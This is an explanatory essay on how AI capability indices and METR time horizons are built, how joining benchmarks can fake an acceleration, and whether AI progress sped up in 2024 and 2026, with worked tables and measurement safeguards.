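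The published index uses a different convention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI plans to keep those values roughly the same as it adds benchmarks. Neither convention affects whether progress appears to speed up, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes every gain in the same proportion.

The assumed shape of the curve does affect the trend. The equation uses the same S-shape for every benchmark, and with a slope of 1, a rise in score from 50% to 73% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. If the true shape differs between benchmarks, some units of capability are larger than others. This is Stevens's problem of equal intervals again, and nobody can check the assumed shape by measuring capability directly.

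The same progress can also look very different on another scale. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI method's capability scores predicted METR's time horizons fairly well (R² of 0.85), using the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58).

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability rises by about one unit, while the predicted time horizon grows from 4 minutes to 3 hours. The best models' capability rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to their time horizon growing by a factor of 7.6 each year.

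### How a join creates a false acceleration

Suppose the best model's ability rises by one unit a year. An old test with a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0 covers the first two years, and a new test with a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 3 covers the next two. The model from year 2 takes both tests. An analyst who wrongly assumes that both slopes are 1 estimates ability from the log-odds of each score, then shifts the new series to meet the old one in year 2.

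| Year | True ability | Score on old test | Score on new test | Measured ability | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 62% | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 18% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | | 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | | 82% | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The measured rate of progress triples after year 2, although the true rate stays the same. With only one shared model, the analyst could work out how far to shift the new series, but not how much to stretch it. The analyst could have caught the mistake by also giving the new test to the year 1 model. It would have scored 5%, which is 1.5 below the next model in log-odds, whereas the gap on the old test was only 0.5.

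The ECI avoids the simplest form of this error by estimating a slope for each benchmark. However, it calculates the gain in capability by dividing the change in log-odds by that slope, so a slope estimate that is 20% too low makes the gain 25% too large.

The problem remains even with correct slopes if models have more than one kind of ability. Suppose that knowledge and reasoning both rise by 1 unit a year until 2024. Every weighted average of the two also rises by 1 unit a year, so we can't tell from the older models which skill a test depends on. Developers then concentrate on reasoning, which starts to rise by 2 units a year, while knowledge slows to 0.5. Tests weighted 80% toward knowledge and 20% toward reasoning show progress of 0.8 units a year, a slowdown. Tests with the opposite weights show 1.7, a large acceleration. A combined index could show either result, depending on which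 tests people chose to write and run.

Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability score predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. That single score still predicted most benchmark results well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then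 added the next data point and repeated the process.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML V2, which a single straight line fitted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

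Ho and colleagues had already found a bend in their capability scores. They estimated that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is five months before OpenAI introduced o1, which counts against the view that reasoning models caused the acceleration. But Ho and colleagues fitted a connected line with one bend, which can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in late 2024 could have made the estimated date too early. Their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none, so the bend is weak evidence by itself.

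Sceptics accept that the lines bend but suspect that changes in the tests are partly responsible. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, just as developers released models trained for that kind of work. The new benchmarks also tend to have steeper slopes, averaging about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks in one refit of the ECI. If a change in the tests bent all three accelerating measures, they do not independently confirm the acceleration. On this explanation, WeirdML V2 shows no bend because it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope.

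Steeper tests alone don't show that the acceleration is false, because the ECI divides by the slopes it estimates. For the sceptics to be right, those estimates must be wrong or the mix of skills must have changed. There is some reason to doubt the estimates, because Ho and colleagues' fitting method penalizes large parameter values, which tends to lower the steepest slopes. In the refit, removing the penalty raises the ratio of new to old slopes from about 1.5 to about 2. If the higher ratio is right, the penalty overstates recent progress relative to earlier progress by about a third, and a 1.95-fold acceleration shrinks to about 1.5-fold.

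This calculation is rough because it uses a plain average over benchmarks that differ greatly in how many models took them. It suggests that errors in the slopes could explain part of the acceleration but probably not all of it. The slopes may also differ for a harmless reason, since most of the scores come from recent models, which are near the ceiling on many old tests, where scores give little information about how steep a test is.

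A change in the mix of skills is harder to rule out, and Epoch AI's robustness checks don't address it. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with only record-setting models, with only the main releases from three companies, and with two daily series, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. It also checked whether removing a data point or a block of days changed which curve was best. The conclusion held when Epoch AI changed how it selected and spaced the data, but it took the capability scores as given in every check, so none could detect a fault in the scale.

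Participants in the debate have proposed more relevant tests. One is to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, so that nobody could have designed them around that model's strengths. Another is to let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before it and models released after it. A third is to replace the logistic curve with other S-shaped curves. Sceptics expect the acceleration to persist with a different curve and to weaken only slightly on older benchmarks, but they say this would not settle the matter.

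That concession is too small. If reasoning models also improved faster on tests that predate them, tests written to suit those models would be a much less likely explanation for the faster improvement. This would be hard to check well, because many older tests are saturated and developers rarely run new models on the others.

The mathematics index is the best evidence for a real acceleration. Epoch AI fitted it to results on individual questions, each with its own slope. The questions are all mathematical, so a shift from testing knowledge to testing reasoning is a less likely explanation for the acceleration. But developers deliberately targeted mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The evidence from WeirdML V2 is inconclusive because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration.

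### The join in METR's series

METR's success curve has the same form as the ECI equation but uses the logarithm of human working time instead of an estimated difficulty. Like the ECI, it combines different tests. The SWAA suite supplies the tasks of up to 30 seconds, and HCAST supplies most of the longer ones. If an HCAST task requires many short actions in a row, a small improvement in the reliability of each action makes success much more likely, as it does for answers that count only if every token is right. HCAST would then separate models more sharply than SWAA, and steady progress would look faster once models moved beyond the SWAA tasks.

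One odd result supports the idea that a single curve fits the two suites badly. Counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The dates don't fit this explanation well. GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, seven times the length of the longest SWAA task. Epoch AI tested for acceleration against a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward, so most of the leading models in that comparison had already passed the join.

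The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models, is a more likely source of distortion in 2023 and 2024. But growth should then have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. On version 1.1 of METR's suite, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months on average between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later, it doubled every 3.7 months, although both models' horizons were well beyond 30 minutes. Neither the join nor the flat stretch explains this faster growth, unless tasks of several hours separate models even more sharply than tasks of one hour.

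AI progress in programming and mathematics therefore probably did accelerate, though by how much is uncertain. The evidence doesn't show that AI improved faster at work that is hard to check, because the three measures that show acceleration include little of that work.

### A second acceleration, measured inside one company

In autumn 2026 METR examined whether progress had sped up again, this time at Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

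METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would be a measurement error. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders can't check the calculation. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's index also uses a different scale from the public one. According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and overlaps too little with Epoch AI's data to compare scores directly.

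The public index gives some independent support. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra. One model above a trend line is not much evidence, and its importance depends on how uncertain the score is. Epoch AI has since adopted a new statistical model, which Barry says gives better-justified estimates of that uncertainty (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Such estimates can show how far sparse data might mislead, but they generally assume that the equation used to calculate them has the right form.

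### A gap that closes on one measure and widens on another

Some developers increase their spending on training every year, while others spend a fixed amount and improve only because hardware and algorithms get better. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) showed that whether the second group will catch up depends on the measure.

Let P(C) be the performance of a model with effective compute C, which counts improvements in efficiency as if they were extra compute. Both developers start with C₀. The first multiplies its effective compute by b each year and the second by a smaller factor a, which is still greater than 1. After t years, the gap between them is

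P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀).

Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run for every choice of a, b and C₀, and "mighty" otherwise. "Meek" refers to the biblical line that the meek will inherit the earth.

Under the paper's first theorem, a measure is meek if it has an upper limit and never falls as compute increases. Such a measure must approach a highest value M as compute grows. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores approach M, though the first developer's gets close sooner. The gap between the scores therefore approaches M − M = 0.

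The theorem covers test accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. It also covers loss with its sign flipped so that higher is better, because loss has a lower limit.

Measures without a limit are usually not meek. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how steadily they grow, such measures are meek only if they grow more slowly than ln(ln C), which is extremely slow. For a measure equal to ln(ln C), the gap settles at a constant, ln(ln b / ln a). For one that grows like ln C, the gap widens by the same amount every year.

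Reliability can be measured on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but engineers often count the "nines" in a success rate, so that 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. If ε is the error rate, the number of nines is log₁₀(1/ε), which has no upper limit. Suppose two models have error rates of 1% and 2%, and their successors some years later have error rates of 0.01% and 0.04%. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.03, while the gap in nines has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6. Someone who needs a usable answer to one question will hardly notice the difference between the later models, but someone who runs a million operations a day will see 100 failures with one and 400 with the other.

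Time horizons have no upper limit either, but the success rate on tasks of a fixed length cannot exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues compared the two measures using METR's success curve and its original doubling time of seven months. They considered two developers, one that triples its spending every year and one that keeps its spending constant. For both, they assumed that hardware improves by a factor of 1.36 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. Effective compute therefore grows about 11.4-fold a year for the first developer and 3.8-fold for the second, so the second takes ten years to get as far as the first does in five and a half. The table applies their constants from March 2023, with both developers starting at GPT-4's level.

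| Years since start | 50% horizon, growing budget | 50% horizon, fixed budget | Gap in horizon | Success on one-hour tasks, growing budget | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | Gap in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours | 51.3% | 29.5% | 21.8 points |
| 5 | 37.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 34.9 hours | 95.8% | 69.3% | 26.5 points |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | 14,200 hours | 99.97% | 97.4% | 2.6 points |

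Between the fifth year and the tenth, the gap in time horizon grows about 400-fold, while the gap in success on one-hour tasks shrinks by 90%, even though both columns describe the same two models. A series that used success rates for the early years and time horizons for the later ones could show the developers converging, then suddenly diverging when the measure changes.

Which gap matters depends on how the model is used. An engineer who checks an agent's code every hour gains little from the more expensive model once both models succeed almost every time, but one who wants to leave an agent working for as long as possible keeps gaining from it. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so cheap programs have caught up at beating humans. The strongest chess programs can still improve against each other. If a dangerous ability does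 most of its harm once a model passes a fixed level, the measure with a limit may be the right one, and restricting a rival's compute would then only delay the rival's access to that ability.

The theorem doesn't specify when convergence will happen. In the example, the gap in success on one-hour tasks grows for roughly three and a half years, peaking at about 34 points, before it shrinks. The peak comes later for longer tasks. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that every developer benefits from the same advances in hardware and algorithms. If the leading companies keep their best methods secret, the others catch up more slowly, and if shared progress stopped, they might not catch up at all. The figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, and METR's more recent results show horizons growing much faster than in the example.

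### Safeguards for a joined series

The most direct way to tell a change in the measure from a change in the trend is to run the old and new measures on the same models for a while. METR did this when it published version 1.1 of its suite. The new version gave a shorter doubling time for the same models, so the revision came from the measurement. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, presents the faster estimates as its most relevant news for people who follow AI. A reader who saw only the old and new headline figures could easily mistake the revision for an acceleration.

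Running both the old and new measures can double the cost of testing, which is already high for long agent tasks. Developers also withdraw old models, so a tester who waits until the old measure fails may be unable to run the new one on the models in the earlier trend.

It takes less work to keep some tasks in both versions. These tasks have to span a range of difficulty, and the models run on both versions have to pass some and fail others, since a task that every model passes can't show how hard a test is. METR's update left about 100 of its 228 tasks unchanged. But a task becomes less trustworthy the longer it stays in use. Models began to reproduce solutions to SWE-bench Verified from memory, for example. Testers can keep the shared tasks private, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair.

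Publishing a result for each task lets other researchers test the assumptions behind a series. Nguyen and Fithian could find the flat stretch in METR's data because METR releases such results. Ho and colleagues had to use average scores because many benchmarks have no other published results. As a result, dividing a benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight in the ECI method, although no model has answered any new questions. Testers can keep tasks secret by publishing results under coded names, but this makes it hard to tell whether a surprising result reflects a model's ability or a faulty task.

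Budgets and scaffolds need the same care. Epoch AI raised its token limit for FrontierMath. Keeping the old limit would have preserved the series but understated what newer models can do. A tester who can afford it should report one series with a fixed budget and scaffold, to show how much the models improved under constant conditions, and another with the best available setup, to show what users could get at each date.

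Anyone who claims an acceleration should also check that it holds on other reasonable scales and with other selections of tests. METR's study of Anthropic is a good example of reporting this openly, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. Such reporting makes for a less striking headline, and researchers can still choose the scales that suit them because there is no agreed list to try.

A forecast should specify the version of the test, the success rate, the budget and the date, as well as how it will be scored if the test is no longer in use by then. After METR moved to harder tasks, for example, nobody could tell which of Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026 was closer. A precise forecast is more likely than a vague one to become impossible to score when testers retire a benchmark. Naming a substitute in advance reduces that risk, but only if somebody has measured how the substitute relates to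 the original.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends relying less on combined scores and more on individual milestones, side-by-side sample outputs from different models, and real quantities such as how many people use AI or what they will pay for it. These are easier to interpret than an index and need no assumption about the shape of a curve. But they are harder to measure, arrive later, and depend on prices, regulation and how quickly people change their habits, so a rise in use doesn't necessarily mean that the models have improved.
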